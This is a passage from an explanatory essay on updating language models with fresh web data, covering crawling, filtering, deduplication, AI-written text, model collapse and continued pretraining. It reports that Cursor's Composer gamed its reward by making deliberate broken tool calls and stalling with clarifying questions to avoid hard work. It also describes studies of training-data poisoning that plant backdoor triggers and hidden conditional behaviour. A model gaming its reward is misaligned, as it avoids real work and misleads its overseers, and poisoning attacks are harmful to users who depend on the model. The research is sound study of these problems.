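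The comparisons between versions of ALAS have no numbers either. Atreja states that DPO helps modestly and that several rounds work better than one, and the introduction still contains the placeholder "XX% → YY%" where a result should be. At best, ALAS shows that existing services can run the loop from web search to new weights and teach a model to answer a small set of questions, but not that the loop can keep running for months without damage.

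### What people supplied

ALAS goes further than scheduled automatic updating because it chooses its own topics, writes its own examples and applies its own promotion rule. But a person still chooses the domain and can supply starting topics. People also set the accuracy thresholds, spending limits and guarded topics, wrote the planner's and grader's instructions, and listed which websites to trust or avoid. They adjusted the grader's instructions based on disagreements found in the 5% spot check.

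Whoever chooses the domain must also notice that the model's knowledge of it has gone out of date, because ALAS doesn't detect this. If tabkit renamed a function, someone would have to ask for a tabkit course. Atreja plans to start updates automatically from feeds that report changes, which would fill this gap for subjects that have such feeds.

### Cursor's updates from user behaviour

Some companies already update the weights of deployed models several times a day, but they use data from users rather than the web. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor researchers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they retrain the model based on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

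They use reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn a high reward more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

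The method works properly only with data from the version being trained, so each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new version and watch how users respond. With more than 400 million requests a day, Cursor can release a version and collect the data for the next step in one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model improved mainly by making fewer unwanted suggestions.

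Feedback like this can teach the model some new things. If programmers on version 3 of tabkit keep rejecting `load`, training will make the model suggest it less often. But the model will learn to suggest the new name, `open_table`, more often only if it sometimes suggests that name already, perhaps because it appears in the open file. A rejection doesn't include the right name, and the model learns nothing about a function that no Cursor user has tried.

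Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that the company releases a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regressions. In trials with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

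Staff had to intervene when the rewards had unintended effects. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which it called a tool incorrectly. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls were never penalised. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this while monitoring the system and changed the reward. Without their intervention, training would have kept teaching Composer to avoid difficult work.

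### How often laboratories update general models

A company can update its coding assistant frequently without its general models learning every day. SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, agreed in 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. Neither account mentions Grok's weights changing every few hours.

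xAI's developer documentation describes Grok as a model with fixed knowledge. It lists a cutoff of May 2026 for Grok 4.7, so by December the model's newest information was six months old. The documentation also says Grok has no information about current events beyond its training data unless developers enable web search or search on X.

A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. xAI generally points a plain model name to the latest stable version, so a developer can receive different weights without changing anything. Like OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o, the changes LatestLY lists for a March 2026 update to Grok 4.20 are improvements in behaviour, such as searching for images at more appropriate times.

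Elon Musk has proposed another way to keep Grok current. In June 2026 he announced that SpaceX planned to release a new model "trained completely from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. Monthly replacement could keep a model's knowledge fairly recent and would avoid the forgetting that repeated updates cause, because each model would learn everything from the beginning. However, SpaceX would have to pay for a full training run every month.

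OpenAI's help pages likewise describe models with their own fixed cutoffs. OpenAI recommends web search and file search to give a model information from after its training ended.

GitHub comes closer to updating knowledge through training, although only for specialised models. *The road to better completions* describes how GitHub trains Copilot's code completion model, partly so that it uses new language syntax and recent versions of programming interfaces. For a related model that predicts the next edit, GitHub reports "several major model updates" since its launch in February, which is far less often than weekly.

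None of these companies publicly describes updating a general model's weights daily or weekly to add knowledge from the web. A laboratory could be doing so privately, but users would expect such a model's knowledge cutoff to keep moving, and xAI lists a single month as the cutoff for Grok 4.7.

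## Finding fresh web data that is worth learning from

An update loop can learn only from pages that its crawler fetches and its filters keep. Developers wrote most crawling and filtering rules to build large general training sets, and some of those rules work badly for keeping a model up to date.

### How a page gets into a training set

Common Crawl is a non-profit whose snapshots of the web supply much of the text in public training sets. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its crawler fetched 2.14 billion pages between 7 and 20 August. Common Crawl announced the archive on 24 August, when its earliest copies were already 17 days old.

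About 0.7 billion of the addresses, or a third, were new to Common Crawl. This fits the 30–40% in the 2024 and 2025 snapshots that Öncel and colleagues used, but the share varies. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 479 million new addresses out of 2.10 billion pages, or 23%.

A page's address doesn't show whether its content is new, because sites can republish old articles at new addresses and add new facts to existing pages. Common Crawl also compares the content of its monthly snapshots and finds very little exact overlap, but that comparison treats a page as different if a single character changes, such as a digit of the date in its header. Neither figure measures how many pages had a fact change, which is what matters for an update.

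The crawler cannot fetch everything, so it favours hosts (roughly, individual websites) with high harmonic centrality. A host's score is the sum of 1/*d* over all other hosts, where *d* is the smallest number of links needed to reach it from each one. A host scores well if many others link directly to it, so a new project's website scores badly until other sites start linking to it.

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, note that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. In their basic model, each crawl fetches a share *c* of all pages, and a share α of pages survives until the next crawl. A page then lasts α/(1 − α) crawls on average, and the crawler misses it in a share 1 − *c* of them. If α were 0.9 and *c* were 0.5, a page would last nine crawls on average, and the crawler would miss it in 4.5 of them. A correction to a page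 that stayed online would have a one in eight chance of being missed by three monthly crawls in a row.

A model of the crawl fits the real data better when it includes a core of sites that the crawler always fetches and a changing set of others that it fetches irregularly. The crawler will therefore probably pick up a correction on a well-linked site quickly, but it may miss one on an obscure site entirely.

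After the crawler fetches a page, software extracts the text and is meant to leave out menus and adverts. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a public training set from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and tested their choices by training small models on the results. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but these versions contained so many menus that the researchers extracted the text again from the original pages. Models trained on the new text did better. The researchers then filtered the text in several rounds.

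| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| English text, without adult sites or very repetitive pages | 36 trillion |
| After removing near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| After further rules about the form of the text (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| After keeping only educational pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

Some of these rules are unsuitable for pages about programming. Following an older dataset called C4, FineWeb drops any page that contains an opening curly bracket, which many programming languages use constantly. It also drops pages where at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, as lines of code often are. The documentation for tabkit, our imaginary library, could easily fail both tests.

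*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), reports that developers usually collect code separately, from public repositories such as those on GitHub. A model trained on FineWeb can therefore still learn programming. But an explanation of why `load` became `open_table`, and what to change in an old project, is often on an ordinary web page, and a loop that follows programming would need different filtering rules to keep that page.

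### Duplicates and corrected facts

FineWeb finds near-duplicate pages with MinHash, which compares the five-word sequences in two pages. Let *s* be the fraction of the two pages' distinct sequences that appear in both. The software computes 112 short numerical fingerprints for each page, and each fingerprint has probability *s* of matching the other page's. It divides the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight and treats the pages as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% when *s* is 0.75 and over 99.9% when *s* is 0.9.

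Correcting a fact barely changes *s*. Suppose an author changes one word on a 600-word page with no repeated sequences. That word belongs to five sequences, so the two versions share 591 out of 601, or 98%, and the software will almost certainly mark them as duplicates. Even if a tabkit tutorial of the same length replaced `load` with `open_table` in ten separate places, *s* would be about 0.85 and the probability of a match over 98%.

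The software then keeps one randomly chosen page from each set of duplicates. A corrected page has a 50% chance of being kept if the set includes one old copy, and a 10% chance if it includes nine.

Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates from FineWeb only within each snapshot, so the old and corrected versions of a page can both survive if the crawler fetched them in different months. They chose this rule because removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, had hardly improved the models they trained. That method cut as much as 90% of the text from the oldest snapshots. In one from 2013, the surviving 10% was worse than the text they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the method had removed them from the early ones. However, the per-snapshot rule also keeps the ageing copies that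 Cheng and colleagues found pull a model's effective cutoff back by years.

A system that trains on new web pages every month could compare them with older pages and remove duplicates, to avoid training on the same text again. But this would discard a corrected page because the uncorrected version was already in the collection. For this reason, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, did not remove duplicates across months by default, but tested doing so in a separate experiment. They trained models with 3 billion weights on monthly web data, removing duplicates either within each month or across windows of ten months.

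Removing duplicates across months helped very slightly on Wikipedia passages that had changed. But it raised perplexity by about 5% on documentation for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and by 1% to 2% on documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Li and colleagues suspect that pages about code are scarce to begin with, so stricter removal leaves too few. The Wikipedia result is mildly reassuring, but it is an average over many passages, so losing a few corrected facts would barely change it.

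One partial remedy is to keep the newest version whenever two near-duplicates come from the same address, but this would not remove outdated copies on other websites.

### Scoring pages for quality

The last filter cut FineWeb by more than 90%. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate its ratings. They ran the small model on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. Training a test model on these pages instead of ordinary FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Öncel and colleagues likewise found that a small, strictly selected set could match one several times larger.

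These are large gains for a filter that needs no human readers. However, the score doesn't measure whether a page is true or recent. Penedo and colleagues also prompted Llama to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, because it would otherwise favour highly technical pages. A clear introduction to fractions from 2014 should do well on this scale. The release notes for tabkit version 3 might not, although they contain what an outdated model lacks. The model trained on educational pages predicted code somewhat better than the FineWeb model did, but that result doesn't measure whether it knows about last month's changes.

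Developing these filters took much human judgement. The team trained over 70 models to compare extraction methods, deduplication rules and thresholds, using an estimated 80,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A self-directed system would have to do this kind of work itself whenever it moved to a subject where the existing filters were wrong.

### Letting a model choose what to crawl

Filtering pages only after the crawl wastes most of the fetching, so *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) scores them for quality during the crawl. The program starts from 10,000 random pages and follows their links. A small text classifier scores each newly found page for its likely value in training, and the program queues the pages by score, highest first. It then takes the top 10,000, follows their links, and repeats until it has 20 million pages.

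The researchers simulated this on a stored collection of 900 million English pages, then trained a model with 411 million weights on the pages from each method. As an upper bound, they trained another model on pages sampled from the best-scoring tenth of the whole collection.

| Method | Pages crawled | Share of the upper bound's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Most-linked pages first | 20 million | 69.5% |
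| Random order | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Most-linked pages first, then keep the best half | 40 million | 83.3% |
| Random order, then keep the best half | 40 million | 87.7% |
| Craw4LLM | 20 million | 95.3% |

Craw4LLM reached 95% of the upper bound with 2.2% of the collection. Yu and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that a crawler guided by links would need 96 million pages to do as well, so Craw4LLM needs only 21% as many. That figure excludes the many pages that Craw4LLM sets aside but still has to fetch, because the classifier can't score a page until it has been fetched. Including those pages raises the figure to 48%.

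In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) found that between 43% and 62% of the variation in page scores is between hosts rather than within them, so the scores of a few pages help predict the scores of the rest of a site. In simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages from each host and then fetched more from the best hosts collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as one that treated all hosts equally.

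Common Crawl's choice of pages to fetch has almost no relation to these scores. Ostendorff estimates that, for a crawl in early 2024, Common Crawl had the addresses of 58 million good pages that it didn't fetch, many from news publishers and scholarly archives. The estimate assumes that the unfetched pages on a site are as good as the fetched ones. Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl, adds that the project aims for a broad sample of the web and was never meant to serve language models alone.

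Neither study tested freshness. Yu and colleagues' crawler has no rule for returning to a page, and a loop that never returned to tabkit's documentation would keep version 2 forever. The classifiers also score all pages by the same standard, regardless of what the model has already learned. Yang and colleagues expect that stronger models could one day propose which sites to crawl and design filters to find what they haven't yet learned. That would be a real step towards self-directed updating, but Craw4LLM is closer to scheduled updating with a better order for crawling pages.

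### Sites that refuse crawlers or charge them

Even a crawler that chooses good pages may also be barred from fetching them. Websites state their rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which compliant crawlers read before they fetch anything else. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) collected these files from about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, classified by Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% completely barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. The share among misinformation sites was 9.1%.

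Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. If a training set started with equal numbers of both kinds of site, and 45% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites dropped out, reputable sites would make up only 37% of what remained. Real collections start with a different balance, and filters or licences can partly offset the loss, but this pattern of blocking tends to reduce the share of reliable news that the system needs.

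The rules in robots.txt are voluntary, so some sites also block requests labeled as coming from AI crawlers. About 17% of the reputable news sites in the study blocked both Anthropic crawlers in this way. In July 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and started a trial that let publishers charge for each fetch.

Payment is easy to automate once someone has set a budget. Judging what a page is worth before reading it is harder to automate, as is negotiating licences with publishers, which people still do. A company with licences can get the newest reporting, but an open project that depends on Common Crawl may have fewer sources over time.

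### Fewer public questions about programming

Programmers used to produce a large supply of fresh training text by asking each other for help. On Stack Overflow, the main public site for this, a typical page had an error message, the code that caused it, several attempted explanations and a mark on the answer that worked. When a new version of a popular library came out, many such pages appeared within weeks.

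Stack Overflow now receives only a small fraction of the new questions it once did. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less reason to use it. The paper estimated that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by a quarter relative to those sites. The decline continued. The site received around 200,000 new questions a month at its height and, according to figures from its public database reported by the news site DevClass, about 4,000 in December 2025.

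Chatbots are probably not the only cause of the decline in new Stack Overflow questions, since it began before ChatGPT and many common questions already had answers. Whatever the cause, a system that learns programming from public discussion has less new material to learn from. Stack Overflow holds more than 20 million questions, and a month's new ones add about 0.02%, so nearly everything a crawler finds there describes older software.

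A programmer's script might fail after the move to tabkit version 3. In 2015, the programmer might have posted the error on a public website and had an answer there the next day. Now the programmer is likely to ask a chatbot, and the exchange stays in the company's records. If the company trains on such conversations, as Cursor does with its users' edits, its model may learn about the problem early, but a system that reads only the web will not.

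Official documentation, release notes, source code and public bug reports are still available. They are often more accurate than forum answers, and they record what changed. They cover less of what goes wrong when people combine tabkit with other software, because its developers may not know about those problems. A loop could fill part of this gap by running the new version and recording which code fails.

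### Text written by machines

Language models write or edit a growing share of what the crawler finds. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. AI-text detectors sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing, so the researchers corrected for these errors using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed.

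Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found a much lower figure, with strong signs of AI authorship on about 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew counted the pages that a single detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also tried to estimate the AI-written pages that detectors miss. Because two careful studies of the same archive differ so much, both figures are best read as rough estimates.

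The share of pages with signs of AI authorship is higher among new pages, which matter more for updating. Pew Research Center found such signs on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That estimate relies on the 10–15% of pages that carry a publication date, which may not be typical, but Pew cites separate research on newly archived websites that found a similar share, 35%.

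Machine-written text is often good, and developers deliberately train on some of it. But it can contain old information under a new date, which is a problem for a model that keeps learning from the web. Before chatbots, an article's date was at least weak evidence of what its author could have known. If someone asks a model with a 2025 cutoff for a beginner's guide to tabkit and publishes it today, the guide will recommend `load`, and a crawler looking for fresh pages will collect it.

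A better-known worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. Rare content disappeared first, because a finite sample from a model tends to leave it out and the next model never sees it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

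Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the old web each time a new model comes out. They compared replacing the data in each training round with adding to it, and worked out the error exactly for a simple linear model. When each round replaces the data, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after the first. When the data accumulate, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times the first-round error, a sum that never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first-round error if the data are replaced and about 1.55 times if they accumulate. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

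The reply is convincing within its limits, but accumulating data means that the training set keeps growing. A monthly loop that trained only on the latest pages would be closer to replacement, while one that also replayed plenty of older data would be closer to accumulation. It also helps that old pages tend to stay online.

Later work suggests that the effect of machine-written text on training depends heavily on the kind of text. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) showed that, in a simplified mathematical setting, even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang et al. (2025) trained language models on mixtures of ordinary web text and machine-written text. When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model, training on large amounts of data reached the same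 loss five to ten times faster than with ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model caused some of the harm that collapse theory predicts. Rephrased pages may be safer because they still take their facts from a human source.

So model collapse looks avoidable if the training loop keeps old human text, checks what it adds, and draws on sources with outside information. I worry more about stale or invented facts in individual pages, which can harm a model long before its writing deteriorates.

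### Text written to mislead models

Some people publish web pages to change what models learn. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues studied how much text this takes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added a small number of documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

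If an attacker needs a roughly constant number of documents, a bigger crawl gives little protection. Most people had assumed that the attacker would need to control a percentage of the data, which would make larger training sets safer. The effect in this study was harmless and easy to measure. It is uncertain whether so few documents could produce subtler behaviour, or whether the effect would last through all the later stages of training.

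Adding clean data may even make poisoned data more harmful. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that had little effect by themselves. When they added contrasting clean examples, the models could learn a hidden behaviour that appeared only under particular conditions. A test that doesn't include those conditions would miss the behaviour. The result may not carry over from fine-tuning to continued pretraining on billions of tokens, but it undermines the assumption that a learning loop can always dilute bad data with good.

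Propaganda can distort a model's answers without a hidden trigger. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the ratings company NewsGuard. The sites have few human readers, and researchers suspect that they are meant mainly for crawlers to collect. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on false claims the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

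In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. Four chatbots repeated such claims in 5% of answers and cited the network in 8%, mostly on obscure subjects that better sources had not covered. The two studies used different questions, which probably explains much of the difference. Many of the chatbots could also search the web, so neither study measures how much propaganda had entered the weights. But reliable coverage is also scarce in the first hours of a news story, when a network that publishes thousands of articles a day can easily supply most of the text a loop finds.

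### Defences, and the cost of waiting

The simplest defence is a list of trusted sources. It suits tabkit well, because tabkit's documentation is the best authority on its function names. Lists also reduce the amount of machine-written text, which Visokay and colleagues found on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites and 27.5% from the least central. But the least central sites include small organisations and personal pages whose content isn't duplicated elsewhere, and trusted sites can host comments, advertisements or articles by outsiders. Someone also has to maintain the list as sites change hands and new projects appear.

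Another defence is to accept a claim only when several sources agree. If three sites each made errors on 10% of claims, independently, all three would be wrong about the same claim only once in a thousand times, but that would rise to one in ten if two of them copied the third. Software has difficulty establishing that sources are independent, because a language model can now rewrite one false report in fifty styles and evade tests for near-duplicates. The rule also delays true news that only one reporter has, and it would reject tabkit's release notes until somebody else had written about them.

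Waiting gives authors time to correct mistakes and other people time to notice a hoax. A training loop might hold each new page for a month, fetch it again, and train on it only if its claims are still there. This works best on sites where somebody checks for errors. An abandoned blog will look the same after a month, and an attacker can leave a false page online.

The faster a subject changes, the more of its facts go out of date during a delay. With *a* now standing for the delay in years, the earlier formula, 1 − e^(−λ*a*), gives the following shares of facts that would be out of date even if the loop learned everything perfectly.

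| Changes per fact per year (λ) | One week | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 2 | 4% | 15% | 39% |

A month's delay matters little for the slower subject but a lot for the faster one, so a sensible loop would set the waiting period by source and by the harm an error could do. It could accept a new function name from tabkit's official release notes the same day, but hold an unfamiliar site's advice about drug doses until a recognised medical body had confirmed it.

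That still leaves cases where the only source is new and unproven. Early reports of a disaster, for example, often get the number of victims wrong, and corrections follow over several days. The pages that could do most to update a model are also the ones people have had the least time to correct.

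## Continued pretraining on new web text

Once a loop has selected its pages, the simplest way to use them is continued pretraining. Two studies measured what a model gains and loses from it. One started with small models trained only on web pages from May 2013 and updated them 113 times. The other took publicly released models and updated most of them once.

### Eleven years of monthly crawls

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, TiC-LM, from 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots dated May 2013 to July 2024. They gave each model the snapshots one at a time, in date order, so that no update could use later data. For the same reason, they left out a common quality filter that had been trained on pages from every year.

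In the longest runs, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and about 2.9 billion from each later month, for a total of 440 billion. The 113 monthly updates took about 4,500 H100 GPU-hours, or 40 per update. On the team's 64 chips, one update takes less than 40 minutes.

Li and colleagues compared each updated model with a reference model that they trained from scratch on all 114 months. Their measure, called regret, is

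R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E*(j)

where E(i, j) is the logarithm of the perplexity, on text from month j, of a model updated up to month i, and E*(j) is the logarithm of the reference model's perplexity on the same text. The subtraction allows for the fact that some months are harder to predict than others. Because regret is a difference between logarithms, e^R is the ratio of the two perplexities. A regret of 0.05 means that the updated model's perplexity is about 5% higher than the reference model's, and a negative regret means that it is lower.

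Average regret on months before the latest update (backward regret) measures forgetting. Average regret on the month of the update measures how well the model learned the new text, and average regret on later months (forward regret) measures how outdated the model becomes if the updates stop.

### Learning rates and replay

Each monthly update needs its own learning rate schedule. In the basic schedule, the rate climbs quickly to a maximum and then falls along a cosine curve until the month's training ends. The best maximum was 0.0001, one thirtieth of the maximum in the initial training. A decaying version also lowers the maximum from one month to the next, so later updates change the weights less. This protects old knowledge, but the model learns less from each new month.

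The replay rule gives a share α of month t's token budget to the newest crawl and splits the rest equally among the t − 1 earlier crawls. If α is 1/2, the last update takes about 1.5 billion tokens from July 2024 and 13 million from each of the 113 earlier months. Li and colleagues also tried α = 1/t, which gives every month the same share, so the newest crawl supplies less than 1% of the text in the last update.

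The table converts the regrets of the 3-billion-weight models into differences in perplexity from the reference model.

| Method | Older months | Month of the update | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 8.5% higher | 1.1% lower | 15.6% higher |
| No replay, decaying schedule | 6.0% higher | 0.2% lower | 16.0% higher |
| Replay, equal share for every month | 0.1% higher | 4.5% higher | 17.8% higher |
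| Replay, half new and half old | 0.7% higher | 0.7% higher | 16.3% higher |
| Replay, half and half, decaying schedule | 0.2% lower | 1.6% higher | 16.6% higher |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | 0.3% lower | 3.8% higher | 17.7% higher |

Without replay, the model learned each new month best but forgot the most. Two methods that discourage change without using old data were much less effective than replay at reducing forgetting. One penalises the model when its predictions differ from those it made before the update, and it left forgetting at 8.5%. The other slows changes to the weights that matter most for older text, and it reduced forgetting only to 5.7%.

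Replay with α = 1/2 and the decaying schedule roughly matched retraining from scratch every two years. It did better on current text, because a model retrained every two years is out of date most of the time. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times the updated model's 440 billion. Retraining every month on the same plan would have taken about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the updated model used.

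Continued pretraining saves compute only if the goal is a current model every month rather than a single good one. The last of the retrained models used 220 billion tokens, half of the updated model's total. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion tokens as well, its perplexity was 2.5% higher than the reference model's on older months and 5.7% higher on current ones.

The model updated with the best recipe was also slightly weaker in general ability, averaging 49.3 on 22 standard tests, compared with 50.6 for the newest retrained model. The updated model's unusual start may explain part of the gap, since a quarter of its training was on text from a single month in 2013. A model that started the same way but then trained on all the other months together averaged 49.9.

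### Replay for fast and slow subjects

The best replay ratio depends on the subject. Li and colleagues measured perplexity on accepted answers from Stack Overflow and from a similar site for mathematics, and on the official documentation for successive releases of PyTorch and NumPy. The next table gives the difference in perplexity from the reference model, with the basic learning-rate schedule.

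| Subject | Current text, no replay | Current text, half replay | Later text, no replay | Later text, half replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 4.6% higher | 6.7% higher | 15.3% higher | 17.1% higher |
| PyTorch | 0.2% lower | 3.3% higher | 19.1% higher | 20.8% higher |
| Mathematics | 3.0% higher | 0.8% lower | 1.3% higher | 1.1% lower |
| NumPy | 7.3% higher | 3.9% higher | 6.7% higher | 4.5% higher |

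Without replay, perplexity on later text was about 19% higher than the reference model's for PyTorch (forward regret of 0.175) and about 1% higher for mathematics (0.013). A model that stops updating therefore falls behind quickly on PyTorch but hardly at all on mathematics.

Replay made the PyTorch and Stack Overflow results worse. PyTorch first appeared in 2016, so replaying crawls from 2013 to 2015 devotes part of the training to text that never mentions it. Replay even raised perplexity on documentation for older PyTorch versions, from 2% below the reference to 2% above. NumPy dates from 1995 and is most prominent in the early crawls. Models trained without replay improved on it until about 2016 and then gradually got worse.

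In runs with half the budget, Li and colleagues varied α, the share of new text, from 0.1 to 0.9. On current PyTorch documentation, perplexity was 8.7% above the reference when 90% of the text was new and 18.6% above when 10% was new. On mathematics, it was 1.6% above the reference with 90% new text and 0.8% below with 10%. They recommend an α of 0.5 or slightly more, a compromise that does not do badly on any subject.

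Under a compromise of this kind, half of every monthly update would come from old crawls, in which every tutorial for tabkit, our imaginary library, calls `load`. This would help programmers who are still on version 2 but slow the model's switch to `open_table`. A loop could replay a lot of old mathematics and very little old text about fast-changing software, but Li and colleagues leave such adaptive ratios to future work.

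*When to Review* proposes choosing the old text one example at a time, much as flashcard programs do. At each review, the software measures the model's perplexity on the example. Examples the model predicts poorly return sooner than those it predicts well. However, high perplexity can mean either that the model has forgotten the text or that the text is outdated. As a model learns `open_table`, old tutorials that use `load` become harder to predict, so this schedule would bring them back sooner.

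Replay also requires a company to keep its old training text, which it may have to delete when a licence expires. *Forgetting in Language Models* tests a substitute in which the model writes its own replay examples before the update. A tiny model with 2 million weights learned four tasks with three-digit numbers, such as adding and sorting, one after another. It forgot none of the tasks when it trained on self-written examples. The method also worked in a more realistic test with ordinary language. However, the model will presumably repeat its outdated facts in the examples it writes.

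### Updating finished models

TiC-LM relies on perplexity. Li and colleagues also wrote questions, but their small models answered so few correctly that the scores were mostly noise. Öncel and colleagues tested larger and far more thoroughly trained models, with up to 8 billion weights, on the Daily Oracle news questions. They continued training each model on pages from after its cutoff, up to June 2025, without adding replay.

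Their main score is Macro-F1. For each possible answer, such as "yes", precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of questions whose answer is "yes" that the model gets right. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the possible answers. If half of the yes/no questions in a test have the answer "yes" and a model always answers "no", its accuracy is 50%. But its F1 is 0 for "yes" and 0.67 for "no", so its Macro-F1 is 0.33.

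| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Change on events after the cutoff | Change on earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The average gain was 0.043 on later events and 0.027 on earlier ones. The Llama models gained less than the others. When Öncel and colleagues repeated two of the runs, scores moved by up to 0.015, so the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B are close to no change. Choosing the best of several learning rates for each model also tends to exaggerate gains. But three Qwen3 models, updated without a learning-rate search, still gained 0.039 on average. The team had to assume a cutoff for these models, however, because their developer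 doesn't publish one.

Each model's average score on thirteen standard tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its starting value, though some individual scores changed more. OLMo2-7B, which gained the most on news, fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on a test of common sense and from 0.92 to 0.88 on basic arithmetic, but gains on other tests offset these losses.

The amount of text mattered little. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma did as well with the 6 billion tokens that had the highest educational scores as with the broader set of 40 billion. For OLMo2-1B, the larger set raised Macro-F1 only from 0.49 to 0.51. Training Gemma on the smaller set seven times did not improve it further. The researchers tracked the progress of two models and recommend short runs because both stopped improving within the first third of training.

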